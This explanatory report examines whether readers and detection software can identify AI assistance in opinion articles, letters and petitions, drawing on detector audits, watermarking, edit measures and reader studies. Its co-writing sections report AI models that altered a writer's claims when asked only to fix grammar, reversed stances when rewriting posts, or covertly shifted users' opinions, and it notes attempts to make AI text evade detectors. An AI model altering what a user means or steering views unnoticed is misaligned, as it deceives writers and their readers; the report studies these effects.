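# Can Readers or Software Reliably Detect AI Assistance in Persuasive Writing?

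## How AI enters persuasive writing and how its use might be found out

Persuasive writing is text meant to change what its readers believe or do, such as an opinion article, a campaign email, a petition or a letter to an official. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, anyone writing such a text has been able to get help from a language model, the kind of AI system that chatbots run on. The help ranges from correcting a comma to writing the whole text, and all of it counts as AI assistance. Readers of the finished text usually see only the author's name.

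It is uncertain how much published persuasive writing has had AI help, because the estimates come from detectors, software that judges from the text alone whether a language model wrote it. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a commercial detector called Pangram on 44,803 opinion articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The share it flagged rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Pangram labelled most of the flagged articles as mixed, attributing some passages to a person and others to a model. Much of the use was by politicians, executives and scientists writing as guests, while veteran columnists showed almost none. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, and the team could not check its results against how the articles were actually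 written. In August 2026, Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reported a count of 310 recent guest pieces in three leading publications. Pangram labelled 10 of them as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI, about one in six altogether. This share is not directly comparable with the 3.4%, because guests use AI more than staff do.

Whether or not a model argues better than a person, its use matters in persuasion because readers judge the speaker as well as the argument. On 24 August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published an article by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller against the US Treasury's interventions in the bond market. Druckenmiller acknowledged using AI when a reporter asked. The *Journal* had not told its readers, and it added no notice afterwards, according to *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*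 (Nover, 2026). Its opinion editor, Paul Gigot, said the test is whether an article reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has "the standing and credibility to make it". But when the journalism site Nieman Lab asked 24 US newspapers, none of the editors who replied would accept an AI-written opinion article, according to *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

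Gigot's position has a precedent in ghostwriting. *AI commentaries are an abomination* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes the newsletter writer Richard Tofel, who says that other people have long written the articles that presidents and chief executives sign, and that readers roughly understand this. Tofel still thinks editors have a duty to know who or what did the writing. The comparison with ghostwriting works best for famous signatories, whose views readers can check against a public record. When the author is unknown, readers may have only the article to go on, and a well-made argument then looks like evidence that the author knows the subject.

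Letters and petitions persuade in a different way, by suggesting how many people hold a view. An official who receives 500 letters against a decision, all worded differently, will tend to conclude that 500 people each cared enough to write. One person with a language model can now produce those 500 letters in an afternoon.

### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens make about 75 English words, so a 300-word article takes about 400 tokens. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model generates text. From the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program then draws one token at random according to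 these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a set limit.

Suppose the text so far is "The council should not close the". The model might give "pool" a probability of 55%, "swimming" 20% and "only" 5%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (the numbers are invented). A random draw from these probabilities yields "pool" just over half the time. If it yields "swimming", the text becomes "The council should not close the swimming", and "pool" is nearly certain to come next.

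A language model draws its words partly at random, favouring those it rates as probable, so two people who make the same request will usually get different text. Someone who suspects plagiarism can search for the original, but AI-generated text has no original to find. Because the draw favours probable words, the model has habits of phrasing that can add up, over a few hundred words, to something a reader or a detector may pick up. Apart from these habits, the words carry no trace of where they came from unless the company that runs the model has deliberately skewed the draw to leave a watermark, a pattern that someone with the secret key can look for.

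Chatbots revise text through the same loop. A user pastes in a text and adds an instruction, and both become part of the "text so far". The chatbot then typically writes out a new version from the first word to the last. When asked to fix the commas, it reproduces the existing word on nearly every draw, but when asked to make the argument stronger, it has much more freedom. Light correction and full composition therefore use the same mechanism and differ in how tightly the user's own text constrains each draw.

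*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to sort a representative sample of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations by topic. About two thirds of the writing requests asked the model to edit, critique, translate or otherwise change text the user had supplied, and the rest asked for new text. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the sample covered only consumer plans, so it excludes campaign offices and public relations firms with business accounts. The figure also counts messages, and a single letter can take ten of them. It covers all kinds of writing, so the proportion for persuasive writing may be different.

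### One article in six versions

In the example used throughout, a resident of a small town wants the council to keep the public swimming pool open and sends the local newspaper a 300-word opinion article. The article might have been produced in any of six ways.

| Version | What the AI did | Source of the arguments | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Author | Author |
| B | Suggested the arguments | AI, with the author choosing | Author, every word |
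| C | Corrected the grammar | Author | Author, apart from the corrections |
| D | Polished the prose | Author | Author and AI together |
| E | Drafted the article from the author's notes | Author's notes, which the AI filled out | Mostly AI |
| F | Wrote the article from a one-line request | AI | AI |

Version B does not fit on a scale from no AI to all AI. The resident in version B asked the model for arguments and then wrote every word herself, while the resident in version D had it only polish her sentences. More of the case in B came from the model, so whether B is "less AI" than D depends on whether one cares about the thinking or the prose.

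Version D raises a different difficulty, which Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) describe in *EditLens*, a study of how to measure AI editing. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, each word has a clear source. But if a model rephrases a person's paragraph, every sentence expresses the person's ideas in wording the model has changed, so no single word can sensibly be labeled human or AI.

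All these kinds of help occur in practice, but their proportions are harder to establish. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote short stories with access to a chatbot. Of their requests, 38% were for editing (roughly version D), 30% for drafting (versions E and F), 14% for opinions or ideas (close to version B), and only 3% for spelling or grammar alone. The proportions may differ in persuasive writing, and a request for a draft does not mean that the writer used it. Still, 14% is enough to show that people do ask for the kind of help in version B.

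### Three ways of finding out

There are three ways to try to find out which version the newspaper has received. A reader may notice something in the text, such as a stock phrase or a rhythm familiar from chatbots. A detector may analyse the wording and return a score. Or there may be a record from the time of writing. This could be a watermark in the words, a log of the conversation on the AI company's computers, or a disclosure by the author or publisher that AI had a part in the text.

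Readers and detectors both judge a text by its finished words, so they can assess any text, regardless of who produced it or when, without anyone's cooperation. Dathathri and colleagues at Google, who built their own watermark, argue that detectors "fundamentally rely on underlying differences between machine and human text", and that these differences may shrink as models improve. Records avoid this problem because someone deliberately added the evidence. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by NIST, the US government's standards institute, separates the two approaches in much the same way, using the term "provenance" for recorded information about where a text came from. It concludes that no single technique is a complete solution.

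A record of AI use is available only if someone makes and keeps it. A text carries a watermark only if the company that runs the model adds one. A store of everything a model has written would be enormous and would raise privacy questions. Disclosure depends on the author's honesty.

Version F contains evidence that all three approaches could use. The resident wrote every word of version B, so it gives readers and detectors no evidence, and better software will not change that. Only a record could distinguish it from the unaided version A, either the log of her conversation with the chatbot or her own account of what she did. A watermark would not help, because the model's own words never entered the article.

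A dispute in late 2026 shows what happens when there is no record of how a text was written. On 25 November the *New York Times* published an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert arguing against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers said it sounded like AI and posted results from the detector Pangram, which attributed more than 70% of the text to AI. Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, got the same result and found that Pangram judged articles by Alpert from the 2010s to be entirely human. Alpert denied using AI to write any of the pieces in question. He said his style had changed over the years, the essay had gone through several rounds of revision with the newspaper's editors, and he had occasionally accepted automatic spelling and grammar suggestions.

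The readers and the detector agree here, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since both judged the same words and some readers may have seen the detector's score first. No public evidence settles the matter. Alpert asked whether writers must now document their process to defend themselves. This is a fair question, because a record of drafts is about the only thing that could clear an author whom a detector has wrongly flagged.

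### Two kinds of error

A reader or detector can miss AI assistance or report it where there was none. The true positive rate is the share of AI-assisted texts that the reader or detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unaided human texts that it flags. If a newspaper ran a detector on 1,000 articles, 200 of them written with help from AI, the true positive rate would be calculated from those 200 and the false positive rate from the other 800.

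| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Unaided | 8 | 792 | 800 |

The true positive rate is 150 out of 200, or 75%, and the false positive rate is 8 out of 800, or 1%. Both come from the rows of the table. The share of flags that are wrong comes from a column and is 8 out of 158, or about 5%. Even with the same detector, this share would change if the newspaper received more or fewer AI-assisted articles.

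For opinion articles, the false positive rate is easier to measure than the true positive rate, because researchers can test a detector on old newspapers. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write one. It flagged 5, a false positive rate of 0.10%. Given the sample size, the true figure probably lies between 0.04% and 0.23%. Nobody has a list of published articles known to have had AI help, so to measure the true positive rate, researchers generally have to produce the AI texts themselves and count how many the detector catches. The result therefore depends on the texts they produce. A detector that catches nearly every article like version F may do much worse on articles like version D.

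Both rates also depend on whether an article like version C counts as AI-assisted. Suppose that 50 of the newspaper's 200 AI-assisted articles had only their grammar corrected, and that the detector flagged 10 of these. An editor who permits grammar correction would move all 50 into the lower row. Although the detector flagged the same 158 articles, its true positive rate would rise from 75% to 93% (140 of the remaining 150), and its false positive rate would roughly double, to 18 out of 850.

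## What counts as AI assistance

"Was AI used?" combines three questions: who supplied the ideas, who composed the words, and who revised them. For most of the six versions of the swimming pool article, the three answers are not all the same.

| Version | Who supplied the ideas? | Who composed the words? | Who revised them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Author | Author | Author |
| B | AI, with the author choosing | Author | Author |
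| C | Author | Author | AI, errors only |
| D | Author | Author | AI, throughout |
| E | Author, with AI additions | AI | Author, if anyone |
| F | AI | AI | Nobody |

A rule about AI may concern only one of these columns. Paul Gigot's test at the *Wall Street Journal*, whether an article reflects the author's original argument, is about ideas. It excludes version F and probably B, but allows D, and also E if the resident's notes already contained her case. A newspaper that bans AI-written prose would reject E and accept B. Both newspapers could say that they don't take AI articles and still disagree about B and E.

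AI revising affects style differently from AI composing, not just less strongly. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares 45,000 human-written and AI-generated texts with 273,420 AI-edited ones on 14 measurable features of style. The fully generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones and higher entropy, a statistical measure of unpredictability. Editing made the vocabulary only slightly more varied and lowered the entropy. A detector trained only on texts like version F may therefore not detect version D.

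### Separable and entangled text

Mixed text is separable if each passage has one author, and entangled if a person and a model have both shaped the same sentences, as in version D. Thai and colleagues call separable text heterogeneous and entangled text homogeneous.

Suppose the resident writes "If the pool shuts our kids wont learn to swim, theres nowhere else", and the chatbot turns this into "Without the pool, our children will have nowhere to learn to swim." The claim and the words "pool", "our", "nowhere" and "learn to swim" are hers, while the model chose the order and the remaining words. There is no right answer to whether a person or a model wrote the sentence, even for someone who watched it happen. A researcher could adopt a convention, such as calling a sentence AI if the model changed more than half of its words, but the label would then record how much the model changed, not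 who wrote the sentence.

*LLM-as-a-Coauthor* (2024) defines mixed text as human text that a machine has revised or machine text that a person has revised. This definition can classify every text, but applying it requires knowing how the text was written. It also puts an article with one corrected comma in the same class as one that a model rewrote entirely.

In separable text, each sentence has a correct label, though it can be hard to determine. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts*, studied texts that people wrote with a model's help. The writers chose among the model's sentences, edited some of them, and alternated between the model's sentences and their own. According to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), runs of sentences by the same author averaged three sentences or fewer in almost half of the 1,445 texts,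 which leaves little evidence of style to judge by.

### Measuring the amount of editing

Individual sentences in entangled text can't be attributed to either the person or the model, so Thai and colleagues ask how much the model changed the original. A computer can measure this in two ways if it has both versions.

One way to measure how much an edit changed a text is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that software computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The embeddings in this study had 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the original has the embedding (4, 3) and the edited version (3, 4), their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point the same way, is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96. The distance is 1 minus this, or 0.04.

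The researchers then converted these distances into scores from 0 to 1. After looking at examples, they scored distances up to 0.03 as 0, or entirely human, so a text with only a corrected comma counts as human. They scored distances of 0.15 or more as 1, or fully AI-generated, because that value best separated the heaviest edits from texts a model had written from scratch. Between the two, the score rises in a straight line, so a distance of 0.04 gets (0.04 − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03), or about 0.08.

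The other way is to measure the share of phrases in the edited version that have a close match in the original. Suppose a model changes "Our kids learn to swim here" to "Our children learn to swim here every summer". The new sentence contains six three-word phrases. "Learn to swim" and "to swim here" match exactly. "Our children learn" and "children learn to" match closely, because "kids" and "children" mean the same thing. "Swim here every" and "here every summer" have no match. Four of the six phrases match, so the share is 67%.

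This second measure ignores deletions. If the model only cuts a paragraph, every remaining phrase still has a match and the score is 100%, even if the missing paragraph held the author's main reservation. Neither measure accounts for how important a change is, so removing one "not" can reverse an article's argument and barely change the score.

Thai and colleagues checked both measures against three people with long experience of AI writing, who judged which of two edited versions of a text the AI had changed more. Agreement among the three people and either measure was about 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The measures are therefore a fair but inexact substitute for human judgment. They also rank everyday requests sensibly. When the team ran human texts through the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" changed them least, and "Summarize this" and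 "Make it more detailed" changed them most.

A newspaper has only the final text, and different originals can lead to the same final text. A smooth 300-word article may come from a resident who writes smoothly, or from a clumsy draft that a model rewrote. Thai and colleagues show mathematically that a detector can do no better than estimate the average change over all the originals that could have led to the text. Suppose that 70% of articles like this one are unaided (a change of 0) and 30% are heavy rewrites (a change of 0.8). The best estimate for each of them is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is wrong for every article. The estimate would also change if more people began using chatbots, even if the text stayed the same. Some detectors get usefully close in practice, but their makers are cautious. *MixDetect* (2026), which estimates AI editing word by word, warns that its estimates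 do not establish authorship with certainty and should not be the sole basis for high-stakes decisions about individuals.

### Four hard cases

If the resident writes her article in Polish and a chatbot translates it, the ideas are hers, but the model produced every English word that the newspaper prints. A count of matching words would find almost no overlap between the two texts, while an embedding that covers both languages might place them close together. Newspapers already have a practice that fits this case. When a person translates an article, the author keeps the byline and the newspaper names the translator in a separate line.

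A person who rewrites an AI draft does the reverse. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece while a model suggested sentences. Many reworded the suggestions to sound like themselves but kept the underlying point. "It's the same ideas, but just written differently," one of them said. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* concludes more generally that editing can bring a text closer to its author while the text still measures as machine-like, so the verdict depends on which of these two qualities is being judged. If the rewriting is thorough enough, none of the model's wording survives, and the case becomes version B.

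The third case is a letter written by someone with weak English and polished by a model. Polishing can change how readers see the writer, even though the ideas and the first draft are the writer's own. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. A model then produced its own version from each writer's rating of the proposition, bullet points or full paragraph, and the writer could edit that version. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. With AI, the odds that a reader took the writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high. Readers also rated the writers as more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5).

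Some of these changes are more troubling than others. An official should treat a letter the same whether or not it seems to come from a native speaker, and the polish may protect the writer from prejudice. But a letter that sounds more certain than its author misrepresents the author's opinion. The overall effect was roughly half as large when the model worked from the writer's full paragraph instead of only a rating. Writers edited the AI's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, even though most said they would not want AI to make their views seem more extreme.

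The fourth case is version B, which presents AI arguments in the author's own words. This kind of assistance may leave little to detect. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot. About half of the 55 used it mainly for information or criticism, or not at all. Their essays covered the same range of meanings as those of people who had no chatbot, while the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster of their own. The groups were small and people chose how to use the chatbot, so the result does not show that asking a model for arguments never changes an essay.

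### Do the ideas matter more than the wording?

Version B and the rewritten AI draft suggest an argument against relying on detectors at all:

1. What matters morally about a persuasive text is whose ideas it contains.
2. A detector has only the wording to go on.
3. The wording does not reveal whose ideas they are.
4. So detectors miss what matters.

The first premise is too strong. Wording can persuade in its own right, as Röttger and colleagues found when they tested their paragraphs on another 8,798 readers. The readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and AI writing persuaded them more when it distorted the writer more. If a model's phrasing makes an ordinary resident sound like an expert, readers have reason to care about the phrasing even if every idea is hers. The premise also makes a lot of ordinary writing suspect. Columnists take arguments from think-tank papers, colleagues and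 other columnists, and few people object as long as the columnist understands and believes the argument. Anyone who thinks version B is worse needs to explain why taking arguments from a chatbot differs from taking them from a think tank. One possible reason is that a great many writers may be consulting the same few models.

The second premise is true of any detector in the sense used here, but an article's wording includes its arguments, and models tend to favor certain kinds of argument too. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy users of the chatbot relied more on statistics and expert opinion than people who wrote alone. Such reliance is weak evidence that any one author used AI, since many people cite statistics without it.

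Most of the disagreement is over the third premise, because a model that changes the words may change the claims. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021 in the style of newspaper opinion pieces. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Told to correct only the grammar, one model returned "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. The models also had expert comments on each essay, and the researchers report that these reduced such changes in meaning, even though some were about content. All three models were small and cheap, so stronger ones may follow the grammar-only instruction better.

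By contrast, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found across more than 880,000 texts that models kept the core content when they polished a text, but made different writers' styles more alike. The two results can both be true if changes of meaning are uncommon but tend to go in one direction. Figures in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) fit this explanation. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna produced its own versions of human posts, 15% of the posts that had rejected climate change became posts acknowledging it, and about 6% of the posts against abortion became posts in favour. Fewer than 1% went the other way on each topic. Software classified the stances, so some of these reversals may be classification errors.

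So the argument holds for version B and for a thorough human rewrite, where there is nothing for a detector to detect. It is weaker for versions D and E. If a model reworked the sentences, it may also have changed the claims, so evidence about the wording is indirect evidence about the ideas.

### Can co-writing change the author's mind?

Several experiments suggest that an author's own ideas can change during the writing, although the discussion so far has treated them as fixed and considered only whether the model preserves them.

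Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations as they typed, from a model the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for or against social media. People with the favourable model were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical model had a similar effect in the other direction.

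When surveyed afterwards about their own opinion, 45% of participants who had written with the favourable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect of these few minutes of writing was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Haste does not explain all of the change in the posts, because people who took four to six minutes also wrote more in line with the model. Even among those whose model argued against their own view, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

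Bhat and colleagues analyzed 1,291 of these sessions to see how the influence worked. If the model had suggested something on a topic, the odds that the writer covered that topic in their own words were 1.65 times as high. Part of this association must come from the model continuing what the writer had already typed. But the models were assigned at random, and people given the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, so the suggestions did influence which topics people chose. The people interviewed still felt in full control because they could always reject or change a suggestion.

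The 2023 survey asked for opinions only after the writing. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, with 2,582 participants, that closed this gap. In the first, on standardised testing, people who wrote with a biased model moved nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a smaller effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. In the second, the researchers recorded opinions on topics such as the death penalty and fracking weeks beforehand. People who wrote with the biased model moved towards its position, while people who wrote alone did not. Warning participants about the bias made no difference. About three quarters of those with AI help thought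 its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

It can be hard to tell who supplied the ideas, because a resident who asked a chatbot for arguments may come to believe them and can then honestly say that the article expresses her own view. Gigot's test would have to distinguish an argument original to her from one she sincerely holds.

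All three experiments on opinions used models that the researchers had deliberately made one-sided. They measured opinions soon after the writing, so it is unclear how long the shift lasts. Ordinary chatbots may shift opinions less, or in less predictable directions. In the happiness study, heavy users of an ordinary chatbot produced neutral essays about 69% more often than people who wrote alone, whereas Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem more extreme. The most likely explanation is that the models in the Röttger study started from a stated opinion and strengthened it, while a chatbot that gets only a topic tends to hedge. Neither study measured whether the writers' own views changed.

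## What readers can tell

To detect AI assistance in a finished text, a reader has to suspect it and then judge correctly whether they are right. Nearly all experiments test only the judging, because researchers tell participants that AI wrote some of the texts and ask them to pick those out. People reading a newspaper or a campaign email get no such warning. Some people judge very well once warned, but hardly anyone seems to become suspicious in everyday settings.

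### Judging after a warning

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. (Russell and Karpinska also worked on the survey of newspaper opinion pages described earlier.) The human articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *Reader's Digest*. For each one, a model wrote an article with the same title and subtitle and about the same length. The freelancers read 60 articles per round, half of them AI-generated, without knowing that the articles formed pairs or being told which of their answers were right. They labelled each article human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote a paragraph explaining the decision.

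In the first round, the AI articles came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four of the freelancers did not use language models, or used them only for things other than writing. They flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and 52.5% of the human ones, so their flags barely distinguished the two, yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The other five often used models for writing work such as editing and copywriting. They flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and 3.3% of the human ones. (The paper's summary table gives slightly different false positive rates for the two groups, 51.7% and 4.0%.) The team found one of these five in its initial group, then recruited four more readers with similar backgrounds, who all did about as well.

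Russell and colleagues call these five people experts, and only they went on to the later rounds. The averages below are calculated from their individual results.

| Source of the AI articles | AI articles the average expert caught | Human articles the average expert flagged | AI articles a majority of the five caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 100% |
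| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| o1-pro, told how to seem human | 74.0% | 7.3% | 100% |

The experts' majority vote misclassified one of the 300 articles and never flagged a human article as AI-generated. Paraphrasing, a common way to evade detectors, made no real difference to the experts. They mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations for correctly identified paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for the originals. For the last round, the team compiled the experts' clues into a guidebook and instructed o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone using it. The experts became less confident, but as a group they still caught every article.

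Voting helped because the experts made different mistakes. If five readers each catch 90% of AI articles and their misses are unrelated, at least three of them will catch a given article 99.1% of the time. If each wrongly flags 5% of human articles, also independently, three or more will flag the same one only about 0.1% of the time. The experts' mistakes were close to unrelated because they attended to different things. One noticed the names of the people in an article, another the quotations, and another how well the argument flowed. Voting doesn't help readers who are guessing. If five people each flag 52.5% of human articles, as the inexperienced freelancers did, a majority will flag about 55% of them.

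An editor deciding alone doesn't have the protection of a majority vote. One of the five experts caught only 17% of the o1-pro articles, and none of those written to seem human, because this reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Another, who had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the round that included Claude's writing. The majority vote flagged none of the 150 human articles, but with a sample of that size, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%.

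### Which clues work

Much of the difference between the two groups comes from what they looked for. Inexperienced readers were making the same mistakes before ChatGPT. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed 4,600 people self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. In the three main experiments, people were right about whether AI had written them 50 to 52% of the time, and paying them for accuracy or telling them after each answer whether it was right barely helped. They agreed with one another more often than they would have by chance, because they shared the same rules of thumb, most of which were wrong.

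| Feature of the text | What readers took it for | What it really indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical passages | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical errors | AI | A human writer |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | AI | A human writer |
| First-person speech, family topics | A human writer | Neither |

Jakesch and colleagues asked separate readers only about the valid clues, whether a text was nonsensical or repetitive. Their answers identified the source 58.8% of the time, more often than people who judged the source directly. Readers' mistaken rules can also be exploited. When the team selected AI profiles that fitted readers' idea of human writing, people judged 66% of them to be human, compared with 52% of the profiles that people had written.

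Russell and colleagues' inexperienced freelancers made similar mistakes. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and thought people write more grammatically than models. The experts knew that models write more grammatically, and they watched for particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", instead of difficult words in general. Vocabulary came up in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. The experts noticed constructions like "not only ... but also", lists of exactly three things, and quotations in which every speaker sounds like the article. They also noticed that models kept switching to "notes" or "explains" where journalists would repeat "says".

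Such clues can become outdated. About two thirds of the GPT-4o and Claude articles mentioned someone named Emily or Sarah, but o1-pro tended to use the names of real people. The clues also lead readers to mistake human writing for AI writing, because people use words like "crucial" too. Vocabulary was among the reasons in 31% of the experts' explanations for their false positives.

Many readers now take imperfection as a sign that a person wrote the text. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people said they recognised human comments by typos, emotion and a conversational tone, and AI comments by polished, generic or repetitive writing. For fully AI-generated text, this works better than the old rule about grammar. But it counts against careful writers and anyone who used a model only to correct grammar. In version C of the swimming pool article, that correction removed typos that would have suggested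 the resident wrote it.

### Why the experiments disagree

In many recent studies, readers still perform close to chance. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 2,318 judgments of short news texts on the website JudgeGPT, where people placed each text on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". AI and human texts got practically the same average score, and none of the six models tested stood out. However, about 98% of the texts were AI-generated, which leaves perhaps 50 judgments of human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. The firmer result is that people who were reading almost nothing but AI text rated it, on average, halfway between machine and human. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent, because 1,054 people rating at least five texts each, as it states, would have made more than 5,000 judgments.

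Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that only two of 24 results on text were clearly better than chance. But Ramos treated each reader as a single observation, however many texts they judged, so a study with eight readers needed an average of about 85% correct to count as clearly better than chance. Two people who rated applications to a physical therapy course identified 97% and 99% of the AI-written personal statements, and their result did not meet that standard. In another study in the review, 17 people who read medical school applications scored 56% on the same kind of text.

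So it matters a great deal who is judging. The best evidence is still Russell and colleagues' first round, because both groups read the same 60 articles. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) found something similar outside English. Nineteen language-technology specialists judged texts in their native languages, nine in all, and averaged 87.6% correct. They noticed that human texts had more exact names, dates and figures, and that the models' texts lacked cultural and religious nuance.

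These specialists also had an easier task than most readers. They usually chose between a human text and an AI text shown side by side, whereas a newspaper reader has nothing to compare an article with. Length and genre also affected their accuracy. It was 50.1% on Arabic tweets, which are short and were shown one at a time, and 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia passages, a kind of text that is common in models' training data. On Chinese student essays it was 97% or more. Opinion articles are closer in length to essays than to tweets, which should help readers, but a petition or a two-line comment may give them very little evidence.

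The models also changed between experiments, so all the numbers can go out of date. Jakesch and colleagues' texts predate ChatGPT, and the newest model in Russell and colleagues' test is from late 2024. The experts' average fell from 93% to 79% between GPT-4o and o1-pro, although almost all of the fall came from one person. Frequent users may keep up by using each new model in their daily work, but nobody has tested this by following the same readers over several years.

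### Opinion writing

Two experiments tested readers on persuasive texts, with discouraging results. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to read two arguments of about 250 words on the same controversial topic and guess which one a person had written. They were wrong 50.06% of the time. The workers were a general sample, so this agrees with what Russell and colleagues saw in people with little experience of AI writing. It does not show how frequent users would do on the same arguments.

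In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people, mostly from a personal network, to write short opinion pieces for and against remote work. All of them had the same chatbot to help. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their work, and nine did not. Tabach paired articles by warned writers with articles by unwarned writers, drawing on 41 articles in total, and asked 251 judges which article in each pair "was written by a human". Over 1,999 pairs, the judges chose the warned writer's article 54.13% of the time. Because every writer had the chatbot, this figure does not measure how well people distinguish AI-assisted writing from unassisted writing.

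The experiment could show whether a warning makes people write, or edit, in a way that looks more human. It does not measure how well people detect AI, because both groups had the chatbot. Most writers in both groups had pasted in at least one of its replies nearly word for word, so in most pairs the question had no right answer.

Even for that, the evidence is thin. The calculation behind the reported significance (p = 0.0002) treats the 1,999 choices as independent, although each judge made about eight of them and each article appeared in dozens of pairs. Tabach acknowledges this. It is better to think of the sample as 21 writers. One of the warned writers never used the chatbot, and judges picked this person's two articles in 72% and 76% of their pairs. Without that writer, the figure for warned writers drops to 52.1%. The p-value for the remaining 1,821 pairs is about 0.07, which is not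 significant by the usual standard even if the choices were independent.

That one writer provides the experiment's closest approximation to a real test of detection, because judges compared an unaided article with an AI-assisted one. They were right about three times in four, mostly from a 150-word preview. The test would be worth repeating with fifty such writers.

### Edited text and training

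Nearly everything so far concerns text that a model wrote from scratch, like version F of the pool article. Researchers have hardly tested readers on human text that a model has revised, although this is probably more common. In another part of their experiment, Zhu and colleagues showed workers the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article together with a version that a model had rephrased for readability, and asked which one was human. The workers were wrong 49.93% of the time. A polished 300-word opinion article might be easier to judge, because the Wikipedia paragraphs averaged about 70 words and even Wang and colleagues' specialists struggled with that genre. But readers of the article would have no original to compare it with. How well frequent users of AI do on such text is unknown, and for newspapers that is probably the most useful thing to find out.

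There are also only a few studies of training. The clearest is *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, by Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025). They gave 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. Both passages in a pair continued the same original text, one in the author's words and the other in GPT-4o's. Half the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right. This half averaged 65.1% correct and improved as they went along, while the others averaged 55.4% and did not improve.

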